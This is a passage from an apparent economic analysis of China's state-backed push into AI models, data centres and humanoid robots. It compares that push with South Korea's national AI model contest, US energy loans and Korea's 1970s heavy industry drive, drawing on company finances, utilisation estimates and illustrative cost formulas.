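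Competition from China may have lowered American prices as well. In August OpenAI announced cuts of 80% and 20% for two of its GPT-5.6 models, and Anthropic dropped a planned price rise, as Liu (2026) reported in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*. But OpenAI credited efficiency gains, and American companies also compete with one another. The customers who benefited were mostly outside China.

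Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their accounts are public. The table combines figures from Huxiu's *MiniMax与智谱上半年财报对比* (2026) with each company's annual recurring revenue, which is a recent rate of sales projected over a full year. The recurring revenue figures come from two Caixin articles, *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) for Zhipu and *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026) for MiniMax.

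| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 954 million yuan (about $142 million) | $117 million |
| Growth over a year | 400% | 283% |
| Net loss | 2.07 billion yuan (about $309 million) | $358 million |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $2.17 | $3.07 |
| Gross margin (a year earlier) | 26.4% (50.0%) | 17.9% (12.1%) |
| Annual recurring revenue, August | $1.6 billion | $800 million |

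If the August figure is right, Zhipu was bringing in almost as much revenue each month as in the whole first half of the year. Sales are growing fast enough that the losses may be temporary. But Zhipu spent 2.13 billion yuan on research in those six months, more than twice its revenue, according to 杨 (2026), in *智谱 2026 年上半年归母亏损 20.71 亿元，同比亏损收窄 12.1%*. Its research spending had risen by a third in a year.

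Investors value the survivors far above their earnings. Zhipu was worth about $80 billion in June, when DeepSeek was seeking a $59 billion valuation (Dina, 2026, *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*). Moonshot's valuation reached $50 billion by September. Some of this wealth exists only on paper. Many early holders of Zhipu and MiniMax shares can't sell until January 2027, and when some MiniMax shares became free to trade in July, the price fell 18% in a day.

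### Who paid for them

DeepSeek had no government fund behind it when it became famous. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its early work. Government control came later. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), officials in Zhejiang province reportedly began screening investors in 2025 before they could meet the company, and some staff had to hand in their passports.

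| Company | Main sources of money |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer |
| Alibaba | Its own businesses and sales of shares |
| ByteDance | Its own businesses |
| Moonshot | Alibaba, Tencent and IDG Capital; later also Meituan, China Mobile and the private equity firm CPE |
| Zhipu | Technology companies, private funds and city governments |
| MiniMax | Alibaba, Tencent and private funds |

Zhipu, which began at Tsinghua University, is the clearest case of direct state backing. In March 2025 alone, investors tied to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu promised it about 1.8 billion yuan. That was a large sum at the time, but less than the company's research budget for the first half of 2026. China Mobile, a state-owned telecom operator, also holds shares in Moonshot, which it bought after private investors had funded the start-up.

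The technology companies have far more to spend than the national AI funds. A commentary in Huxiu said ByteDance's capital spending could reach $70 billion in 2026, more than eight times the size of the national AI fund. Alibaba funded its own models and at least two of its rivals.

The timing also counts against the national funds as a cause. The AI fund dates from January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous. The venture capital guidance fund followed in December. All six companies in the table had released models by then. Private money was also getting scarcer when most of the start-ups needed it. Sun cites a 70% fall in investment in Chinese AI companies in 2023, so plentiful capital can't be the whole reason so many companies entered.

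### What the state did contribute

Protection from foreign rivals is probably the state's largest contribution. Singer and Sheehan note that regulation and censorship shielded Chinese technology companies from Western competitors, which let them grow quickly at home. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent earned much of the money they now spend on AI in that protected market. American AI developers also refuse to sell there, which adds to the protection. But a closed market protects three companies as well as 300, so this protection is not a reason to subsidise new entrants.

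Public universities matter too. Moonshot's co-founder Yang Zhilin taught at Tsinghua, although he had also worked at Google and Meta. According to Miao, 38% of the researchers who publish at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China and 24% in the United States. China would have educated most of those who studied there even if it had not named AI a priority industry.

Local governments subsidised entry directly. Qian found that dozens of cities pay 500,000 to 5 million yuan for each AI model a company registers. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its top reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Hangzhou offered 50 million yuan for a foundation model, a general model that others can build on. Some cities also hand out vouchers for computing time.

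These rewards are large compared with the cost of adapting an existing model. MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 to rent the computers that trained its M1 model, less than Xuhui's top reward of about $715,000. A company that only adjusted an open-weight model could have profited from registering it. Cities cite the number of registered models as a sign of success, but Qian warns against reading it that way.

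Still, this is a small waste. If each of the 971 "large models" had received 5 million yuan, the total would have been 4.9 billion yuan, about 1% of what Barwick and colleagues estimated for entry subsidies to shipyards. The true cost also includes vouchers, cheap offices and state shareholdings, which nobody has added up.

The state also became a customer after R1, when state-owned companies and local governments rushed to use DeepSeek's models even though many were deep in debt. Their demand helped spread a model that already existed. Singer and Sheehan think officials partly wanted to look competent to their superiors.

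Defenders can reply that the many entrants were valuable even if the state did not fund the winners, because hundreds of teams trained engineers and spread methods. The career of MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, offers some support. He had been a vice-president at SenseTime, which grew during the earlier boom in face recognition, when the government was buying surveillance systems on a large scale. That looks like a spillover from one push to the next, though one career can't show how common such cases are.

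There is less evidence that the many firms that entered in 2023 helped the leaders. Most of the visible copying is by other developers learning from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Registrations of new models jumped about six months after DeepSeek released R1, which fits Qian's description of companies rushing to release their own. If the main spillover comes from a few strong developers who publish their work, a government that wants more spillover would do better to reward publication than registration.

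### Why weak firms leave faster than shipyards did

Subsidised shipyards stayed open for years after demand collapsed, but AI companies have given up developing models much faster, for reasons that have little to do with policy.

A new shipyard cost billions of yuan, and its owner could not use the dock for anything else. A model developer rents most of its computers and employs hundreds of people rather than thousands. When 01.AI stopped trying to train leading models, most of its training team moved to Alibaba, and the company carried on as a service business. A mayor has little reason to rescue a model when the company can survive without it. Customers can also switch to a better model by changing a few lines of code, so a weak developer can lose its sales within weeks.

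Releasing open weights speeds this up. After Moonshot published K3's weights, any Chinese company could run, study and adjust the model. Barwick and colleagues found no sign that shipyards learned from one another in this way. Publishing weights brings the market close to the earlier single-prize example, in which one success can serve everyone.

Releasing models openly also makes it harder for developers to recover their costs, which is Hausmann and Rodrik's worry about quick imitation. Alibaba can give models away and earn money from its servers, but Moonshot has to sell something. It has considered a second listing in Shanghai to raise cash, according to Ruberry (2026), *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*. If developers respond by keeping their best models private, China will lose much of the benefit that made duplication tolerable.

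### The cost of dividing scarce chips

Staying near the front of the market costs much more than entering it. Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion. Models of that size need thousands of advanced chips, which China can't freely buy and doesn't yet make enough of. Demand for K3 strained Moonshot's computers within weeks of the model's release.

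When the number of chips is fixed, each additional developer leaves fewer for the others. Suppose that the computing power needed for a leading model doubles every d months, and that n developers share a country's chips equally. Compared with a single developer that had all the chips, each would lag by:

delay = d × log₂(n)

If d is six months, two developers would each be six months behind, six would be about 15 months behind, and ten would be 20 months behind. This exaggerates the real delay, because developers learn from one another's published models, some find ways to train with less computing power, which is how DeepSeek became famous, and the largest companies hold far more chips than the rest. Still, the formula captures a delay that did not arise in shipbuilding, where a new yard could buy more steel.

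The shortage may soon worsen. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer rent any chips abroad (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

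Under those conditions, helping another start-up enter adds an idea but no chips, and giving it a voucher for computing time may take that time from a stronger rival. Idle data centres can solve the problem only if they have suitable chips that work together. Merging every developer into one would also be a mistake, since China would be relying on a single developer. Nor could the government force ByteDance to give its chips away without discouraging it from buying more.

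Concentrating chips also requires someone to choose who gets them. In 2023 an official making that choice would probably have favoured Baidu, which had just released China's first prominent rival to ChatGPT, while DeepSeek was still unknown. By late 2026 officials could judge developers on three years of released models, prices and customers, and give public computing power to those that had done well with less of it.

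## Data centres and humanoid robots: where failure costs more

A data centre is a warehouse of computers that other firms rent. If one fails, its owner has already paid for the building, power lines and chips, often with borrowed money, while a company that stops training AI models can hand back its rented computers and find other work for its engineers. Chinese local governments have backed hundreds of data centres since 2023.

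### Sending the computing west

In early 2022 Beijing launched "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a plan to move more of the country's computing inland. The east had about 80% of the computing capacity and the west had 70% of the renewable power, according to Irene and Nick's ChinaTalk article *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*. The planning agency reasoned that electricity could make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs. But chips and construction cost far more than operation. The article cites an estimate that electricity is about 5% of a large centre's total cost over three years, so halving the power price would save only 2.5% of the total.

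Remote sites also have drawbacks. Data takes longer to reach customers in the east, and in 2021 northern, eastern and southern China had 87.5% of the trained staff. Irene and Nick conclude that most new capacity went to the outskirts of rich eastern cities. However, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), who mapped more than 1,000 sites for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, see the industry moving inland. The city of Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, fits both accounts because it has cheap power but is also fairly close to Beijing. It has attracted DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba.

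Local governments planned data centres before they knew which locations would work. Companies and local governments proposed more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the west, according to Leia Wang. In *全国500座智算中心*, 赛格大道 (2026) blames officials' performance targets, which count money invested, racks installed and theoretical computing power. The targets leave out price and reliability, which matter to companies that rent chips. Even Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan.

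Developers have since scrapped more than 100 projects, but the number of AI computing centres operating in China rose from about 150 at the end of 2024 to more than 500 by June 2026. In July 2026 Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, announced a computing park costing 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion), as Chen (2026) reported in *Backlash vs boom*.

### How empty are the centres?

Leia Wang writes that many data centres have stood idle or run at 20–30% of capacity since 2023. Other reports give similar or worse figures, but they measure different things. A figure can be based on the racks that hold machines, the time that chips are busy, or the hours that customers pay for. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) lists five such measures. It also criticises a widely quoted claim, that up to 80% of China's data centres are idle, for mixing ordinary data centres with AI ones.

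Several of the reports also use the same example, which can make one bad centre look like a pattern. Irene and Nick, Guancha, and 科技四少 (2026) in *警惕算力泡沫* all describe a western centre where machines filled less than half the racks and ran at under 30% of capacity.

Two national estimates are more useful. Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud put average use below 30%, and explained it with a formula:

productive share = speed factor × load factor = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

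The speed factor is the share of its rated performance that a working chip delivers, and the load factor is how fully the chips are occupied. A fully occupied centre would therefore still score only 60%. Commentators who say that 70% of the computing capacity is idle are including the performance lost by chips that are in use.

The other estimate comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. It found that Chinese centres supplied about 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025 and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. But 434,000 chips would supply 3.8 billion hours in a year. If those chips provided all of China's AI computing capacity, each would need to be more than twice as fast as Nvidia's H100. The estimate therefore probably leaves out much of the capacity that the large technology companies use themselves,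 which is also the busiest.

### What demand did in 2026

Chinese users and companies processed more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up 40% in three months, according to Economic Daily's *算力涨价，还会涨多久？* (2026). Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu raised their computing prices, some by more than 30%, which would have been hard if usable capacity were plentiful everywhere. Alibaba's chief executive said that almost none of its chips were idle. In November he warned that cloud growth could slow from 53% to 30–45% until the company's own chips arrived, according to Sean's *Alibaba Cloud* (2026).

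China's AI computing capacity also grew quickly, reaching 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier, according to 新华网's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. Use had to grow about 2.5-fold to keep the same share of the chips busy.

The result is a split market. 科技四少 reports that leading platforms keep 90–95% of their capacity in use, while many small centres use 20–30%. Everlyn and colleagues found that new AI data centres fill remarkably fast, despite high vacancy across the industry. The mismatch persisted in late November 2026, when an executive at a Shanghai network company said in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time."

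### Why chips sit idle during a shortage

Advanced chips in large, well-connected groups are in short supply. 赛格大道 estimates that SMIC can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, while demand for Chinese AI chips exceeds 4.2 million. Small centres can't fill that gap with their existing equipment.

Training a large model means splitting the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If the links between them are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting. According to Guancha, a poorly connected cluster of 1,000 chips can do less useful work than a well-tuned cluster of 200. Joining ten small centres in ten cities doesn't solve this, because the links between cities are slower still.

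Software is also a problem, because Chinese centres use chips from many makers, each with its own programming tools. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) warns that a company can face high costs to rewrite and adapt its code when it moves a model from one maker's chips to another's. A centre with an unpopular chip may therefore find few customers even at a low price. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* reports that operators in Zhengzhou gave away computing vouchers to attract users.

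Inference, the work of running a finished model, should suit small centres better. It needs fewer chips at a time, and CAICT expects it to become most of the demand. But a chatbot has to answer quickly, which favours centres near its users, and its customers use it at the same hours. Remote centres can more easily take jobs that can wait, such as analysing documents overnight. Some western hubs are poorly suited even to those jobs, because they hold mostly general-purpose computers rather than AI chips.

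### What a failed data centre leaves behind

A new owner can use a failed centre's building, cooling and power connection if the location suits customers. The chips can be moved, and some developers have sold theirs after failing to find long-term clients, but chips lose value quickly. 科技四少 says that makers now release a new generation about every 12 months, and that AI equipment may be worth using for less than two years.

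Empty racks and short-lived chips make each other worse, as an invented example shows. Suppose a centre pays 200 million yuan for 1,000 chips and their servers, and 10 million yuan a year for power and staff. The table gives what it must charge per chip-hour to break even.

| | Chips last five years | Chips last two years |
|---|---|---|
| All hours sold | 5.7 yuan | 12.6 yuan |
| 30% of hours sold | 19.0 yuan | 41.9 yuan |

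The worst case costs seven times as much as the best, so the operator of a half-empty centre can't simply wait for demand to catch up, as a railway operator might. A two-year life is probably too pessimistic for the better chips while export controls keep them scarce, and the price rises of 2026 should have extended their useful life. Older chips that few programs can use benefited less.

In the first quarter of 2025, 128 data centre projects had planned investment of more than 430 billion yuan, according to 科技四少. Barwick and colleagues estimated that shipyards received almost the same amount in total entry subsidies by 2013, though the data centre figure includes companies' own money and plans that may never go ahead. Sinnet, a listed data centre company, installed a record 26,000 racks in 2025, but had customers for only about 60% of its racks and lost 759 million yuan.

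Beijing's main remedy is to pool the spare capacity. Under a 2025 plan, the industry ministry aims to connect most of the country's public computing by 2028, so that a customer in one city can find and rent chips in another. CAICT describes regional versions in Shanghai, Hubei, Sichuan and Shenzhen. Shenzhen's platform rents idle chips to animation and design firms, an arrangement that suits animation because computers can draw each frame of a film separately. By July 2026 the national network had connected about 70% of AI computing resources, yet estimates of average use were still around 30%. Connecting a centre helps customers find it but doesn't improve its chips or software.

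Beijing may also accept some waste for the sake of its power system. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the new five-year plan treats computing as a source of electricity demand, and that western centres could absorb surplus wind and solar power. This is a benefit if the power would otherwise go unused, but an empty centre uses very little of it.

### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots have attracted the newest crowd of firms. In November 2023 the industry ministry issued guidelines that described them as a potentially disruptive technology, and provinces and cities soon wrote their own plans and set up funds. More than 150 makers entered within two years, according to Leia Wang. In the first nine months of 2025, start-ups working on robots and other machines that use AI to act in the physical world raised about 50 billion yuan in 610 funding rounds. The average round was only 82 million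 yuan, but the total was close to the national AI fund's 60 billion.

In November 2025 the planning agency's spokeswoman, Li Chao, warned that too many similar robots could crowd the market and squeeze out research. If most of the robots are alike, the 150 makers are making only a few separate bets.

Dividing the orders also slows learning. If robot costs fell with experience at the same rate as battery costs, they would be about 46% higher with 150 equal makers than with ten sharing the same orders. The actual difference could be smaller, because makers can buy motors, gears and sensors from the same suppliers, as carmakers did with batteries.

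Unitree, the best-known maker, started in 2016, seven years before the guidelines. As with BYD, China did not need 150 entrants to have it. Unitree raised nearly 1 billion yuan from private investors and state-backed funds after the guidelines came out, and funds from Beijing and Shanghai later bought shares. After its robots danced on state television's 2025 New Year gala, private share sales reportedly valued it at more than 15 billion yuan. It then applied to list in Shanghai at a target valuation of 42 billion yuan. These valuations reflect what investors expect and are weak evidence that the robots are useful.

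A failed robot maker probably costs less than a failed data centre. Its engineers and suppliers can work for rivals, and it doesn't own a building full of ageing chips, though its customers may be left with machines that nobody repairs. Many failures may be yet to come. Leia Wang reports that investors in practice expect returns within three to five years, so those who bought in during 2025 will want their money back between 2028 and 2030.

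### Beijing's campaign against involution

China's leadership has launched a formal campaign against involution, the price-cutting competition described earlier. Its tools include industry pledges, a few state-brokered mergers and a draft change to the Pricing Law that would ban sales below cost. Leia Wang sees no meaningful results so far. The pricing rule would also be hard to apply to AI, since models cost a lot to train and very little to copy, and companies such as Alibaba give some of them away.

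In August 2025, the planning agency promised to prevent disorderly competition and "follow-the-crowd" investment in AI. The Reuters commentary *China backseat driving risks sending AI off course* agreed that data centres were wasteful but doubted that the planners could do better, noting that DeepSeek had emerged without their attention. The agency has since tightened approval for large new data centres.

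The October 2026 guidelines added that officials responsible for major losses from blind investment will be held to account, according to Reuters. But they also call for more computing power and a faster rollout of humanoid robots. An official can pursue that expansion now and face any penalty for losses later, perhaps after moving to another post.

In November 2026 Xiao Yuanqi, a deputy head of China's financial regulator, said that concentrated AI investment raises borrowing costs for traditional industries, which then invest less and become riskier borrowers, according to AsiaOne. Economists call this crowding out. Suppose banks have 100 billion yuan to lend and factories would borrow all of it at 4%. If data centres borrow 30 billion whatever the rate, interest has to rise until the factories want only 70 billion. The country loses what the factories would have produced with the other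 30 billion and gains what the data centres produce, which may be little if most of their chips are idle. The extra interest is not itself a loss to the country, because lenders receive it.

Xiao's warning was about AI investment worldwide, so it is not an official verdict on China's own push. The state influences lending in China so heavily that a traditional firm might be refused a loan rather than charged more for it. But the pressure on Chinese lenders and investors could grow. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent $20 billion on equipment and buildings in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and all three spent more cash than they brought in, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

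### A second stage, or a late correction?

Most of these measures are poorly suited to removing weak firms, the step Hausmann and Rodrik advise after encouraging entry. Officials could still present them as the second half of such a plan, since the order of events fits. Tighter approval stops new projects but leaves existing ones alone, and it could even protect a half-empty centre from 2024 by blocking a better one in 2027. The 2009 freeze on new shipyards didn't clear out the weak ones quickly either.

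A planned second stage would also have set rules for ending support before paying out any money. The electric car subsidies came closer to this, because their rising range requirements automatically ended support for cars that fell short. A similar rule for data centres would tie subsidies to the hours customers use rather than the racks a city installs. Computing vouchers can work that way if users can spend them at any centre.

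Lack of money may do more than the warnings to limit new projects. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan thinks that much of the local spending on such campaigns is wasteful case by case but can pay off overall, and that earlier campaigns for the internet and AI had a real effect. Local governments were richer then. Their revenue fell from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, so they can afford fewer new projects but also fewer rescues.

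The evidence fits a late correction better than a planned second stage. The number of centres more than tripled in the 18 months after 2024, even though the planning agency had been warning against copying for much of that time. The new threat to punish officials for big losses may not speed up closures, because a city can keep a centre running at 20% of capacity on its books as an investment, but officials have to explain the loss once they shut it down.

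## Contests and loan portfolios outside China

A government can also set the number of entrants and the schedule for eliminating them before it pays out any money. South Korea did this in 2025 with a contest to build national AI models. It planned to start with five teams, drop one about every six months, and finish with two.

### South Korea's AI contest

The science ministry wanted a Korean model that performed at least 95% as well as the world's leading models. It chose five teams based on written applications and presentations. The teams were led by LG AI Research, the telecom operator SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage, NC AI (part of a games company) and the cloud arm of Naver, Korea's main search company. Kakao, KT and the small start-up Motif Technologies were not chosen.

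The five teams were to share 200 billion won (about $150 million) of support, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). Inven Global reported that each would get 2.8 billion won for data, plus access to shared data worth 30 billion won, which saved them from each buying the same material. Upstage, NC AI and LG had priority for chips. SK Telecom and Naver got none that year because the ministry was renting chips from them.

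The first cut, in January 2026, removed two teams instead of one. NC AI finished last. Naver scored high enough to advance, but the ministry disqualified it for using parts of Alibaba's Qwen models to process images and sound, according to SemiAnalysis. The rules required teams to train their models from scratch. This excluded the lightly adjusted copies of existing models that Chinese cities have rewarded, but it also stopped a team from saving money by reusing a free component. The ministry then opened an extra place and let the eliminated teams apply for it. Naver declined, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), and Motif got the place.

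In August the ministry cut Motif, although its model scored highest of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used benchmark. Lee (2026) reports the scores in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*.

| Team | Index score | Share of Motif's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 47 | 100% | Cut |
| Upstage | 37 | 79% | Stayed |
| SK Telecom | 35 | 74% | Stayed |
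| LG AI Research | 31 | 66% | Stayed |

Motif's model ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, so the three remaining teams were further behind the leaders than these percentages suggest, and well short of the 95% target on this index.

Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25. Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* that the ministry said Motif did worse on usability. The best and worst teams were only 4 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 on expert reviews and 5 on user tests, and a different team led each category. Slightly different weights might have produced a different result. Motif asked for its detailed scores and objected to the decision, but the ministry dismissed the objection, according to ZDNet Korea.

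The ministry had a reason to look beyond benchmarks, since a model that nobody uses is worth little, and SK Telecom already had large commercial customers. But officials turned Motif down in 2025, and it got a chance to compete only because the first round left a vacancy. It then built the highest-scoring model in the contest, and officials turned it down again in 2026. With so few places, a judging panel can easily miss a strong firm that an open market would have let in.

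The contest itself is cheap. Renting about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips per team for six months costs 40 billion won each, or 120 billion won for the three remaining teams, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. SemiAnalysis thinks the early results show that a decent model may cost less to train from scratch than most people assume.

Korea now wants more than a decent model, though. Ryu Je-myung, a vice science minister, said in October that companies and experts agreed Korea could not catch up by dividing resources among competitors. He called equal competition with American companies unrealistic and said Korea should aim to come close to China's best open models, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. If the computing power needed doubles every six months, three equal teams would each be about nine and a half months behind a single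 team with all the chips, under the formula for dividing scarce chips.

The government has responded with a separate programme that has 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money, about 39 times the cost of the chips for the contest's third round. Most of that money will buy 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, and private investors have to match it, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). Parliament passed the budget on December 2, with 4.6 trillion won for the new model, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026). ByteDance alone could still spend up to 20 times as much on equipment and buildings in 2026.

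The ministry first considered giving this money to the contest's two winners. The science minister told parliament that it dropped the idea because a tenfold increase in chips for two companies would look like favouritism, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. The ministry will now hold an open competition and buy shares instead of giving grants. One opposition lawmaker worried that the government would press companies to supply the private share of the funding, which he put at 11 trillion won.

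The old contest continues, and its two winners are due in February 2027. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts the contest still has a purpose, because if the new programme produces a stronger model, companies and public agencies would probably choose it.

Eliminated companies have found other public work. In September a group led by Naver Cloud won a government project to build a cybersecurity model, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). Kakao and KT, which had missed out in 2025, were chosen along with SK Telecom to run a public chatbot service with a budget of 250 billion won next year, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The companies had to compete for this work, so it wasn't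 a rescue, but it does show that losing the contest harms a large Korean company less than the word "eliminated" suggests.

### American energy loans

Since 2009, the US Energy Department has lent to a few dozen clean energy and car projects or guaranteed their loans. The best-known failure is Solyndra, which made tube-shaped solar panels. It borrowed about $530 million under a government guarantee and went bankrupt in 2011, after cheap conventional panels, many of them Chinese, undercut it. Tesla, the best-known success, borrowed $465 million in 2010 and repaid it in 2013, nine years early.

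Four other early borrowers defaulted: Abound Solar, Beacon Power, Fisker and Vehicle Production Group. The department limited some of its losses by paying out the loans in stages. It stopped lending to Abound after about $70 million of a planned $400 million, and to Fisker after about $190 million of $529 million, because the companies had missed their targets. With Solyndra, however, it agreed early in 2011 to new terms that would repay private investors before taxpayers if the investors supplied another $75 million. The company failed anyway, and the department refused a second rescue.

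In 2014 the department reported losses of $780 million and interest income of $810 million, and supporters said the programme was in profit. That comparison leaves out the interest the government pays on the money it lends. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, included that interest in a 2015 report and estimated a net cost of $2.2 billion over the life of the loans, plus administrative expenses. Later department reports put losses at about $1 billion, roughly 3% of the money paid out, and interest received at several billion.

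A 3% loss rate is low for risky projects, but a lender's profits can cover only a few failures. Suppose it earns one percentage point a year more than it pays to borrow, for ten years. It gains about 10 on each 100 lent, so one total loss wipes out the gains from ten good loans of the same size. A lender also can't make up for its failures with one huge winner, as a venture fund can. Tesla, for example, could never owe the government more than the loan and its interest.

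Critics therefore object that taxpayers bore Solyndra's losses without sharing in Tesla's gains. The department had negotiated warrants, which are rights to buy stock at a fixed price, on up to 3.1 million Tesla shares at about $7.50 each. But the contract cancelled them if Tesla repaid early, which it did. After later stock splits, those shares would number about 46 million. At $100 each, far below Tesla's price at the end of 2025, they would have been worth $4.6 billion, several times the programme's losses.

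That figure is the most the warrants could have earned at that price, and it depends on one extraordinary company. The public also gained in ways that don't appear in the loan accounts, such as tax revenue and a larger electric car industry, but nobody knows how much of that would have happened without the loan. Tesla raised $226 million by listing its shares only months after getting the loan, so it had other sources of money, although the loan may have reassured investors.

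Since 2025 the US government has taken stakes in companies more often. In August 2025 it agreed to buy about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using money that earlier programmes had promised the company, mostly as grants. The Energy Department also took warrants for 5% of Lithium Americas and 5% of its Nevada mining project when it renegotiated a $2.3 billion loan. By the end of 2025 the government's Intel shares were worth far more than it had paid.

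These deals address the complaint about Tesla, because taxpayers now gain if the company does well, but they don't make the government better at judging companies. Officials considered Intel too important to lose when it was struggling, and as a large shareholder the government has one more reason to rescue it or steer customers towards it. A few big stakes also don't spread risk across many companies, which is how a venture fund survives its failures.

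### Korea's heavy industry drive

South Korea's best-studied industrial push involved few firms and came long before AI. In 1973 President Park Chung-hee's government chose six sectors: steel, other metals, ships, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. State-controlled banks lent at very low interest rates to selected companies, many of them part of large family-owned groups. The government expected the companies to export, and those that performed badly risked the credit freezes that Hausmann and Rodrik describe.

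Nathan Lane studied the drive in *Manufacturing Revolutions* (2025), using newly assembled industry data from before, during and after the policy. For each year, he compared the gap between targeted and other manufacturing industries with the gap just before the drive, much as the solar study did with cities.

Two features of the drive make the comparison more convincing. The United States had begun withdrawing troops from Korea, and Park wanted industries that could support a defence sector, so he wasn't just backing industries that were already about to grow. The drive also ended suddenly after his assassination in 1979, which makes it possible to see what happened without the support.

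Lane found that the targeted industries grew faster than the others during the drive and became stronger exporters. Industries that bought their products, such as those that used Korean steel, also benefited. The gains lasted after the support ended, and some appeared only then. An evaluation in 1979 would have missed part of the benefit, just as the solar estimates that stop in 2020 leave out the later losses.

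The method compares targeted industries with others, so it can't show whether the country gained more than it spent. If the drive took loans and engineers away from textile makers, the textile makers' slower growth would make the targeted industries look better. The method also doesn't test whether the performance conditions mattered, because it compares whole industries rather than firms under strict and loose conditions.

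Kim, Lee and Shin found more mixed results using data on individual factories in *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy* (2021). Output and labour productivity grew faster in the targeted industries and regions. But although support went to a few selected firms, capital and workers were divided less efficiently among the factories there, so total factor productivity for those industries and regions as a whole did not rise relative to the rest.

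### Who can stop the money

| | Number of bets | Who stops support | What losers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese push | Often hundreds of firms per industry | Mostly the city that backed the firm | Ask that city for help, or find another |
| Korean AI contest | Five teams, later three | The ministry, on planned dates | Object, or apply to another programme |
| US energy loans | A few dozen borrowers | The lender, when a borrower misses a target | Ask for easier terms |
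| Korean heavy industry | Six sectors, mostly a few large firms in each | The central government, through its banks | Lobby as major employers and exporters |

When a Chinese city lets a factory close, it bears the loss, while firms in other cities get most of the benefit of reduced overcapacity. Korea's science ministry gains nothing locally by keeping a weak team, and it can move the chips to a stronger one within months. In the shipbuilding model, returns were higher when support was temporary and went to a selected group of yards. A design like Korea's makes such support easier to end on time.

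Backing only a few teams reduces the chances of finding a winner. In the earlier single-prize example, where each entrant had a 5% chance of success, five independent entrants would have had only a 23% chance of producing a winner. Five established teams should each have better odds than 5%, but Motif's history suggests that officials can't reliably tell in advance which five to choose. Regular chances for outsiders to enter would reduce the risk of missing a winner at little cost, but Korea's contest offered one only by accident.

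Contests among only a few firms can also produce losers that are too large to abandon. In 1978 the Korean government persuaded Daewoo, one of the country's big business groups, to take over an unfinished shipyard. Daewoo collapsed in 1999, and the state-owned Korea Development Bank became the yard's main owner. The bank put in more money during a slump in the 2010s and kept control until 2023, when the Hanwha group bought the yard.
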